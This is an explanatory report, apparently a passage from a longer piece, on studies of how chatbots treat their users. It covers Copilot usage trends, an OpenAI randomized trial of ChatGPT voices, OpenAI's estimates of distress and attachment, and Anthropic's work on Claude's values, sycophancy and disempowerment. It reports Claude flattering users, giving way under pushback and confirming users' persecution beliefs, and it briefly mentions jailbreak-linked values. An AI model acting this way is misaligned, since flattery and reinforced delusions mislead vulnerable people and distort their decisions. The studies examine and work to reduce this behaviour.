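A larger study of a different product also found that individuals' habits changed little. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024, using classifiers to label each conversation's purpose and subject and whether the user completed the task. Changes in the whole user population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Someone looking only at the totals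 might have concluded that people were learning to use the assistant for more complex work.

People who became heavy Copilot users already differed from other users in their early conversations. The same could be true of OpenAI's heavy users, and their emotional conversations would then reflect who becomes a heavy user more than the effects of heavy use. Hicke and Tomlinson labeled what users were trying to do, not how Copilot treated them, so their results don't show whether Copilot's behavior changed. They published only figures that combined more than 200 users, which shows that a study can follow individuals without publishing any one person's trend.

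### What the randomized trial adds

People choose how they use ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell from platform data how the assistant affects them. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most of OpenAI's classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Speaking aloud might make people more emotional, or people who want an emotional conversation might prefer to speak.

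In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people and gave them special ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. Rather than leaving use up to them, the researchers asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who completed the study each received $100.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined three versions of the assistant with three kinds of daily task. One version used text and the other two used voice. The "engaging" voice had standing instructions to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions, while the "neutral" voice was told to stay formal and even-toned whatever the user felt. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such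 as how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything.

The large excess of cues in voice conversations disappeared. Both the participants and the assistant generally showed more emotional engagement in text than in voice. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who seek emotional conversations tend to choose voice, which would explain why voice conversations on the platform contained more cues.

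The comparison between the two voices is the most relevant to how an assistant treats its users, because the researchers set the assistant's personality. The engaging voice triggered the assistant classifiers more often than the neutral one. Fang and colleagues also applied classifiers for supportive and socially improper behavior. By these measures, the engaging voice gave empathetic responses in 43% of its messages, compared with 29% for the neutral voice. It failed to offer support in 8% of messages, compared with 13% for the neutral voice.

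A few lines of hidden instructions made ChatGPT treat two randomly chosen groups differently for a month. Both groups had the same mix of tasks, so their requests don't explain the difference. The researchers produced this per-user divergence on purpose, and the classifiers detected it.

The effect on users was less clear. Participants shared problems, sought support and showed distress when the chatbot was unavailable at similar rates with both voices. With the engaging voice, they made more small talk and disclosed more information and thoughts about themselves, but not more feelings. Phang and colleagues found no significant evidence that the assistant's personality changed users' behavior. This weakens the idea that an expressive assistant quickly makes its users more emotional, at least in people paid to talk to it for a few minutes a day.

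The share of empathetic messages also varied a lot within each condition. In the text group, an average of 47% of the assistant's messages were empathetic, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between any two groups' averages. Much of this variation probably comes from the tasks, since a question about gratitude invites more empathy than one about budgeting. Comparing participants with the same task and version of the assistant would show how much variation remains.

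Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people and other things that an analysis of chats cannot. When the researchers accounted for time spent with the chatbot, the voice groups ended the month slightly less emotionally dependent on it than the text group, by 0.11 points for the engaging voice and 0.07 for the neutral one on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and people who socialized less at the start tended to use the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

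More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the study. If their reasons for dropping out differed between conditions, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

In a later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the 28-day study to examine whom people want to confide in. They found that daily conversations shifted participants' preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In separate experiments, they asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had originally wanted a human. This shift could affect the platform data, because a person who receives support from an assistant may bring it more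 personal problems, and its replies would then become more emotional.

The trial did not test memory. Participants in the text and voice conditions could use memory and custom instructions, and the researchers neither required nor prohibited this. Phang and colleagues write that they would consider requiring or prohibiting it if they repeated the trial. A participant's assistant may have become warmer over the month because it remembered earlier conversations, but readers cannot tell from the published comparisons whether this happened. Few participants resembled the platform's heaviest users. Average use was a little over five minutes a day, and the maximum was about 28.

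### Shares of users and shares of messages

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment. These came with an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that aimed to improve its replies in such conversations. For each problem, OpenAI gave a share of the users active in a given week and a share of messages:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
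|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is many people. The newsletter Platformer calculated that 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the same calculation gives 1.2 million for emotional attachment. The categories overlap, so adding these figures would count some people more than once.

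The share of users is higher than the share of messages in every row, but this could be true even if the signs weren't concentrated in a few people. If every user sent five messages a week, and each message had an independent 0.03% chance of showing attachment, about 0.15% of users would have at least one such message. Both percentages match OpenAI's figures.

The conclusion changes if people write more than that. The average number of flagged messages per flagged user is

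(share of messages ÷ share of users) × average messages per user

If the average user sends 25 messages a week, users with signs of attachment have about five flagged messages each. If the flagged messages were spread randomly across users, about 0.75% of users would have one, five times as many as OpenAI reported. For psychosis or mania, the formula gives about 3.6 messages per user, but the 0.01% share of messages is rounded, so the true average could be from about two to five. The calculation does not work for suicide, because the message count includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the user count includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

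False alarms can inflate the share of users who show signs of attachment more than the share of messages that do. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Suppose that classifiers wrongly flagged 0.005% of all messages for attachment, that users sent 25 messages each, and that a single flagged message was enough for a user to count. These errors would make up only a sixth of the flagged messages, but because they would be scattered over many people, they would add about 0.125% of users, most of the 0.15% reported. OpenAI does not explain how it decides that a user shows signs of attachment, and a rule that required several flagged messages would be much less sensitive to such errors.

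Weekly figures also don't show whether the same people appear each week. If they do, 0.15% of users have a lasting attachment. If an entirely different 0.15% appear each week, nearly 8% of a stable user population would show signs of attachment at some point in a year, most of them briefly. OpenAI could tell which is closer to the truth from user histories like those in its study of voice users, but its October report contains only the weekly estimate.

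OpenAI measured the assistant's behavior separately and estimated that the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across these areas. It did not report whether the remaining failures were spread over many users or repeatedly affected the same few.

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses, and the reviewers agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. A small difference in how an assistant treats two users could therefore be hard to establish even if people read the conversations.

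### Newer evidence

OpenAI's later publications focus more on model tests than on users. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, which documents the model's safety tests, OpenAI introduced an emotional-reliance test that checks whether replies break its rules on unhealthy attachment. The October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.986, up from 0.688 for the August version. In November, OpenAI reported 0.945 for its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant. These scores can show that a new model handles the test conversations slightly worse, but they do not measure how many people are attached to it.

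OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests could catch behavior that develops over many messages and that a single-reply test would miss. The update reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gives no new estimates of how many show signs of distress or attachment.

Public posts offer some indirect evidence of a trend. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. People post about what they find interesting or worrying, so these increases may reflect more public discussion as well as more emotional use.

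Estimates of personal use also vary widely with the definition. OpenAI's large study of consumer use, published in September 2025 and summarized in *How people are using ChatGPT*, found that people used ChatGPT as a therapist or friend in about 2% of messages, according to Gizmodo. An internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the New York Times has a much higher figure for a broader category. About 15% of conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's researchers also warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions instead of resolving them.

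## Anthropic's studies of Claude's values, flattery and effects on users' autonomy

Anthropic has studied Claude's conduct without the per-account label histories that OpenAI kept for its heavy voice users. In three large studies from 2025 and 2026, its researchers labeled conversations with Clio to learn which values Claude expresses, how often it flatters people who ask for advice, and how often a conversation might weaken someone's own judgment. These labels go much further than Clio's early questions about topics. But each label describes a single conversation, so none of the studies shows how Claude treats the same person over time.

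### Which values Claude expresses

Many questions people ask an assistant have no single right answer. If someone complains that their job no longer suits them, Claude might suggest reshaping the role or learning new skills. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, would say that the first suggestion expresses "personal agency" and the second "professional growth". They define a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seems to influence a reply. They judge this from the text alone and make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

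Anthropic's researchers began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A model removed those in which Claude mainly reported facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in Claude's replies and the values the user voiced, and labeled Claude's response to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance.

The rules were stricter for users than for Claude. To protect privacy, the model could list only values the user had stated outright. In one of the paper's examples, somebody choosing between a resort and a modest campground says that a reunion should strengthen family bonds. The model may record "family bonds", but it may not infer from the difference in cost that the person wants poorer relatives to be able to come. This keeps the model from guessing at users' values, but it also leaves out much of what Claude may be responding to.

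Human reviewers found that conversations were correctly sorted into factual and subjective 94% of the time, and that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation in 98.8% of cases. The 98.8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer can accept "helpfulness" as a fair description of a reply even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own replies.

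The model found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Users' values were more varied, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8% of conversations.

Claude's values depended heavily on the task. It tended to express "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. For each pairing of a value with a task, the researchers calculated

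(O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

where O is the number of times the two occurred together, E is the number expected if they were unrelated, and p and q are the overall shares of the value and the task. Results above 4.33 counted as significant. Historical accuracy scored 24.55 for controversial events, which is strong evidence of a link. But the score measures how certain a link is, and in a sample this large even a weak link can be certain. If a value appeared in 10% of all conversations, and a task made up 10% of them, the value would need to appear in only about 10.7% of conversations about that task to pass the threshold.

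Claude also strongly supported the values users expressed in 28.2% of conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. It acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. These figures add up to 64.3%, the share of conversations in which the model found any user values. Within that group, Claude was supportive about two thirds of the time and resisted about one time in twelve. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people sought harmful or unethical material, and reframing was more typical of conversations about mental health and relationships.

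Huang and colleagues found that Claude sometimes expresses the same value as the user, which they call mirroring. Among conversations where the user had voiced a value, Claude did this in 20.1% of those where it was supportive and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Of the findings, this one bears most directly on differences between users, because two people with the same problem might get different advice if one talks about honesty and the other about loyalty. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, since Claude expresses clarity in one conversation out of six anyway. The researchers leave open whether mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic, which can't be determined from their labels. If Claude praised the beekeeper's weak argument against her parish council, "encouragement" would be an accurate label even if the praise was undeserved.

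The researchers note that they could not study patterns over time. In keeping with Clio's minimum group sizes, they also removed any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations. Some rare values that passed this filter were useful because they pointed to possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. These undesirable values, including "dominance" and "amorality", mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 each. The researchers passed the possible jailbreaks on to Anthropic's safety teams.

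### The same request in another language

A follow-up from July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, did more to separate Claude's behavior from what users asked for. It covered 309,815 conversations, divided evenly among three models and 20 languages. According to The Decoder, the conversations came from two weeks in May. The researchers merged the thousands of values into 339 and looked for those that tend to occur together, which gave them four scales, such as one from warmth to rigor. They then compared models and languages while controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed in each conversation.

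Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. Such a difference would last because most people keep using the same language, and what they asked for would not explain it. This resembles per-user divergence, although it affects whole groups of users and may partly reflect what speakers of each language expect.

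The differences between models were small compared with the variation between conversations. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 toward deference. If the positions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both models, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time.

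The four scales together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Some of the total variation might come from lasting differences between users, but measuring that share would require at least two conversations from the same person. With only one chat per person, an analyst can't separate differences in how Claude treats people from the ordinary variation between one person's chats. Anthropic names age, profession and region as possible influences to study next.

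### Flattery in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations in which people ask what they should do, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to a crush. A classifier found 37,657 of these in data from March and April 2026. Health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

A second classifier checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped people read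 romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Claude's rate of sycophancy was highest in conversations about spirituality, but more sycophantic conversations were about relationships than any other topic. Based on the published percentages, there were about 1,130 of them, or a third of all sycophantic conversations. Anthropic therefore focused on relationships when it set out to improve Claude.

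Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Staff checked a small subset of its grades, using conversations that users had allowed them to read, but the post gives no error rate. That omission matters especially for spirituality, where reasonable people would disagree about whether an assistant that goes along with a tarot reading is flattering the user or respecting their beliefs.

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. But more frequent pushback can explain only a little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, which was 16 percentage points above the average. Six more conversations in every hundred, each with a risk 9 points higher, would add only about half a point. Either pushback has a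 much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or something else, such as one-sided accounts, matters more.

The effect of pushback could also lead Claude to treat users differently. Someone who habitually objects might receive flattering advice twice as often as someone who doesn't. What they asked for wouldn't explain the difference, because an objection is not a request for praise. To test this, Anthropic would need to compare several conversations from each user.

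### One conversation per user

Anthropic began the guidance study with a million randomly chosen conversations, which it "filtered for unique users" to get roughly 639,000. This most likely means that it kept one conversation per person and dropped about 361,000 repeats. Anthropic doesn't say in its post how it chose which conversation to keep. It describes the guidance conversations as roughly 6% of a million, but there were 37,657 of them, which is 3.8% of a million and 5.9% of 639,000, so the percentage must refer to the filtered sample.

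The filter corrects the original Clio study's overcounting of frequent users. Frequent users are still more likely to be in the sample, but each counts at most once.

However, the filter also removes the information needed to tell whether flattery is concentrated among a few users. Suppose that 5.9% of the 361,000 dropped conversations were also requests for guidance, and that users who had asked for guidance once were no more likely than others to ask again. In about 1,260 cases, the dropped conversation and the one Anthropic kept from the same user would both be requests for guidance. If every user had the same 9% chance of being flattered in each conversation, Claude would have flattered the user in both conversations in about 10 of these cases. If Claude always flattered the same 9% of users and no one else, it would have done so in about 113.

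Anthropic could publish that number without revealing anyone's history. Readers would need to interpret it carefully, because people with relationship problems are likely to ask about them more than once, and Claude is more sycophantic on that subject with everyone.

In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic counted repeat users but did not report removing them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes a sample of about 4.5 million conversations, 131,484 of which Anthropic classified as emotional. In every category, users averaged at most 1.15 conversations. This is good evidence that a few very active people did not drive the results. But it doesn't show that emotional use is spread evenly, and Anthropic notes that it does not rule out power users. If the sample included one in 50 of all conversations, a person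 who had 50 emotional conversations in the two weeks it covered would appear in it about once.

### From the findings to new training data

Anthropic used the guidance study to train its next models. Its researchers identified the kinds of pressure that led Claude to give in, such as criticism of its first assessment or a lot of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Aggregate results were enough because the scenarios required only the patterns of pressure, not anyone's actual messages.

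Testing the new models did require real conversations. Anthropic used ones that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview part of each conversation as if they had written Claude's replies themselves. This makes it harder for them to stop being sycophantic, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

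Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved in other areas. One user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy, then objected to the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer, whereas Opus 4.7 explained that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, since much else changes from one model to the next. The choice of test conversations may also have favored the new models. If some were conversations in which Opus 4.6 had failed, the test would cover that model's particular weaknesses but not those of its successors.

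Anthropic used this technique only to compare models, but it could also test whether memory changes Claude's behavior. Researchers could give one model the same conversation several times and vary only what it remembered about the user.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Flattery is one of several ways an assistant can weaken a person's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a paper by researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. It considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

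All three could happen to the beekeeper. Claude might convince her that the old bylaw protects her hives when it doesn't. She might ask whether the council's clerk is a bad person and adopt Claude's verdict. Or she might send a neighbor a furious letter that Claude wrote, in a tone she would never normally use.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. They drew 1,499,397 conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model screened out those with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding, as well as those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 for each kind of potential on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

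| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each kind of severe potential occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

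Opus 4.5 also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely. The most common was vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation, with severe cases in about one in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in about one in 1,200, and severe dependence on Claude in about one in 2,500. Severe cases of treating Claude as a superior authority were rarer still. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these conditions were more serious.

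Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or society, and fewer than 1% of those on software development.

Clio's cluster summaries describe some of the severe cases. In one cluster, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. In another, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to it. Distortion of users' beliefs tended to grow during a conversation, while requests for moral verdicts or scripts mostly stayed at the same level. The researchers estimated these patterns from descriptions of whole clusters, and such descriptions can overstate how many conversations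 in a cluster show a problem.

Some users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. The researchers found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

### How reliable the severe ratings are

To check the ratings, a person labeled 50 English conversations that users had shared as feedback, giving each one seven ratings. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a labeler who called everything "moderate" would meet it for every correct answer except "none".

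Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often the model wrongly gives a severe rating. The reported rate for distorted beliefs amounts to about 1,140 severe conversations. If the model mistakenly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screening, those mistakes alone would produce about 1,100. The screening could also make the reported rates too low. In a test on feedback data, it removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. The published error bars cover only random sampling error, and Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

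The ranking of subjects is more trustworthy than the exact rates, because errors would have to differ greatly between subjects to create a gap as large as the one between relationships and software.

### Users' ratings and the rise over time

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

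The researchers found that these conversations scored well within each subject area, so the high ratings are probably not just a result of people using the thumbs down to complain about broken code. The ratings suggest that a company can't rely on users to report disempowerment. They don't show that people prefer to be disempowered, since nobody saw what Claude might have said instead.

Among users who had acted on Claude's advice, approval fell below average when the conversation contained signs, often including regret, that their value judgments or actions had been distorted. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they still believed them.

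Developers use ratings like these to build preference models, which predict what people will like and reward an assistant for it during training. The researchers tested one such model on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make disempowerment much more or less common.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued gradually for months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. Personal subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within the highest-risk subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

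The mix of people who give feedback may also have changed. Suppose that 1,000 ratings include 500 complaints about simple failures and 20 conversations with disempowerment potential, or 2%. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 20 conversations will make up 2.7% of the remaining 750 ratings. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

Following the same users over time would help explain the trend. If the rate rose among users who had given feedback all year, a change in who gives feedback could not be the reason. In the Copilot study described earlier, most of the change in the totals came from new users, not from changes in existing ones. Anthropic used feedback for the trend because it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. That limit protects users, but it meant the data came from people who chose to give feedback.

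### What single transcripts hide

Sharma and colleagues write that they wanted to measure every form of disempowerment but that "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts". They call the lack of context across conversations a consequential limitation. One reason they chose the four conditions that might make harm more likely is that a single transcript can reveal them.

This restriction affects what can count as severe. For distorted actions, a severe rating requires someone to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. A person who asks Claude about work, money and their marriage in separate chats fits that description, but no single transcript shows it. Each chat might be rated mild, a level for which the researchers' scale gives the example "should I send this now?". This may be one reason distorted actions were the most common kind of potential at the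 mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level.

The severe ratings may therefore depend partly on how people organize their chats. One cluster of severely dependent users had conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges. Someone who spread 300 exchanges over 60 short chats could be equally dependent but never receive a severe rating.

Researchers can also miss a user's regret. If the beekeeper sends the furious letter Claude wrote and says in a new chat a week later that she regrets it, the original conversation contains no sign of harm. The new chat might reveal her regret, but it may not show what Claude wrote. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their rates of actual disempowerment as likely minimums.

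Single transcripts also cannot show whether the 76,000 conversations a day in the researchers' example are spread over many people or concentrated on a few. If they are concentrated, those few people would be at greater risk, because the researchers expect repeated disempowerment to compound. A person who acts on false beliefs then asks for advice about situations those beliefs helped create.

A conversation sometimes shows a user's longer history with the assistant. In one cluster of severely attached users, people had written "memory files" or similar documents with the assistant's name, anniversary dates and a shared past, so that the same boyfriend or wife would return in each new chat. The contents of these documents were visible in the conversation, but a built-in memory feature may be much less visible. In its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic analyzed transcripts without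 files, attachments or other associated data.

Memory could also reduce the problem. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that knows a user's values might be less likely to override them. To test this, researchers would need to compare the same people's conversations before and after Claude gained memory.

The restriction to single transcripts comes more from policy than from technology. A few months later, the guidance study matched conversations to users to remove repeats. Sharma and colleagues recommend that future studies cover several sessions and include interviews with users. Anthropic writes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and that studying disempowerment "at the user level" could help it recognize sustained patterns. To do this, it would need to connect signs of crisis, attachment or dependence in one chat with those in the same person's other chats.

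## Outside researchers study Claude data: the 2026 pilot and its privacy audit

In the studies of Claude described so far, Anthropic chose the questions and had a stake in the answers. In a 2026 pilot, announced on August 26, it let three outside groups choose the questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic already knew and trusted all three. It believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

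Each group wrote a set of facets, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received totals and cluster descriptions but never saw a conversation. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai. METR studied the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by people who had let Anthropic train its models on their data. Anthropic left business customers out of all three samples.

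### One attempt at the real data

Anthropic's own researchers reword their facets over several weeks as they see results. The outside groups couldn't, because every new batch of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their facets on WildChat, whose conversations are public, so they could check Claude's answers against them. They then had one run on Claude data.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's rehearsal. For each facet, the researchers labeled 10 random WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote the prompts until the model labeled all of these conversations correctly.

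A perfect score on 10 conversations is weak evidence that a classifier is accurate. One that is right 80% of the time would get all 10 right about one time in nine, and more often if its designers keep adjusting it to those same 10. The first score is more informative because it shows how poorly a reasonable-sounding question can perform before anyone checks it.

Stanford also ran its facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether they separated conversations or gave nearly all of them the same label. The measure was normalized entropy:

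−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

Here K is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of conversations in category i. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. The facet for how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75, so its labels vary. They could still be wrong, since labels assigned uniformly at random would score close to 1.

Testing questions on WildChat is also imperfect because it contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the cluster descriptions misleading.

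### What Anthropic could withhold

The agreements let Anthropic review the work for only four things: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Its partners were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic also helped word the facets, paid for the runs, and made the final decision on which data to share.

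Before sharing anything, its staff read every cluster description. Anthropic reports how much they redacted or removed:

| Group | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford (without the removed facet) | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

For Stanford, the share of conversations is more than twice the share of clusters, so the affected clusters were larger than average. Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse and redacted only the misuse clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues describe the removed material more broadly, as conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies, and put it at fewer than 5% of all conversations. The difference matters to anyone studying misuse because, by Anthropic's account, most of the misuse is still in the data, whereas Stanford's wording suggests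 that it is gone.

Anthropic told the researchers what it had altered and why. It later checked their write-ups for accuracy and asked them to correct how they described its tool. It had broader powers over a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where it could redact anything that was not already public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

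Anthropic also published the exact outputs that the three groups received, so other researchers can reanalyze the clusters and counts. They can't check whether Claude labeled the conversations correctly, and neither could the three groups.

### Stakes, teaching and time saved

Stanford's full paper on how people work with Claude appeared in November 2026 and covers 249,834 conversations. In 72% of them, the user led the work and Claude assisted. About half contained some friction, such as a misunderstood request, and users took steps to resolve it in 78.7% of those cases.

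Among conversations with a task whose stakes Claude could assess, 56% involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or had serious consequences if it went wrong. In its announcement, Anthropic reported this as more than half of Claude conversations. But 34% of the sample had no task whose stakes Claude could assess, so the share of the full sample is about 37%.

In one comparison, the Stanford researchers examined whether Claude behaves differently with different groups. Among the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations each, people in countries that scored higher on a published index of AI preparedness more often asked Claude to help them understand something. How often Claude taught was only weakly correlated with the index (0.16). Shao and colleagues conclude that countries differ mainly in how people use Claude, not in how it behaves. With so few countries, though,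 the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the data don't rule out a sizable difference in how often Claude teaches.

The Stanford study also shows how analyzing each chat separately can hide what a user does. Users started over in only 0.8% of conversations with friction, but Shao and colleagues warn that this figure covers only restarts within the same chat. If someone gives up and opens a new chat, which is probably the more natural way to start over, the two chats appear unrelated in the data.

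METR is estimating how much time Claude Code saves. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared this with the time the task actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time than older ones. In data from an earlier study of developers, Claude's estimates correlated with the real times. The estimates could still be consistently too high, but this error would largely cancel out when METR compares models. However, if programmers give a new model work that suits it better, some of the apparent improvement would come from their choice of tasks.

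At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic still listed METR's write-up as unfinished, along with Oxford's.

### Warmth, refusals and eccentricity

Oxford is studying how people feel while they use Claude, and how this relates to the way Claude behaves. According to Anthropic's summary of the early results, four pairs of behaviors tended to appear in the same conversations:

| Claude's behavior | The user's reaction |
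|---|---|
| Being warm | More positive |
| Refusing or disagreeing | Pushing back |
| Being eccentric | More intellectually engaged |
| Simply helping | Apparently satisfied |

The researchers also looked at how states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment occur together. The pattern closely resembled one from a separate study of everyday internet browsing, so some of what people feel while using Claude may not be specific to AI.

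The finding in the first row doesn't establish that Claude is warm with some people and cool with others, or that the people it is warm with are happier as a result.

One difficulty is that users influence Claude too. A cheerful person may get a warmer reply, and a single label for a whole conversation doesn't show who was friendly first. Similarly, people push back when Claude refuses, but Claude may also disagree more often with someone who keeps arguing. The randomized ChatGPT trial found no significant evidence that a more expressive voice changed how users behaved, so Claude's warmth may not have caused a user's good mood.

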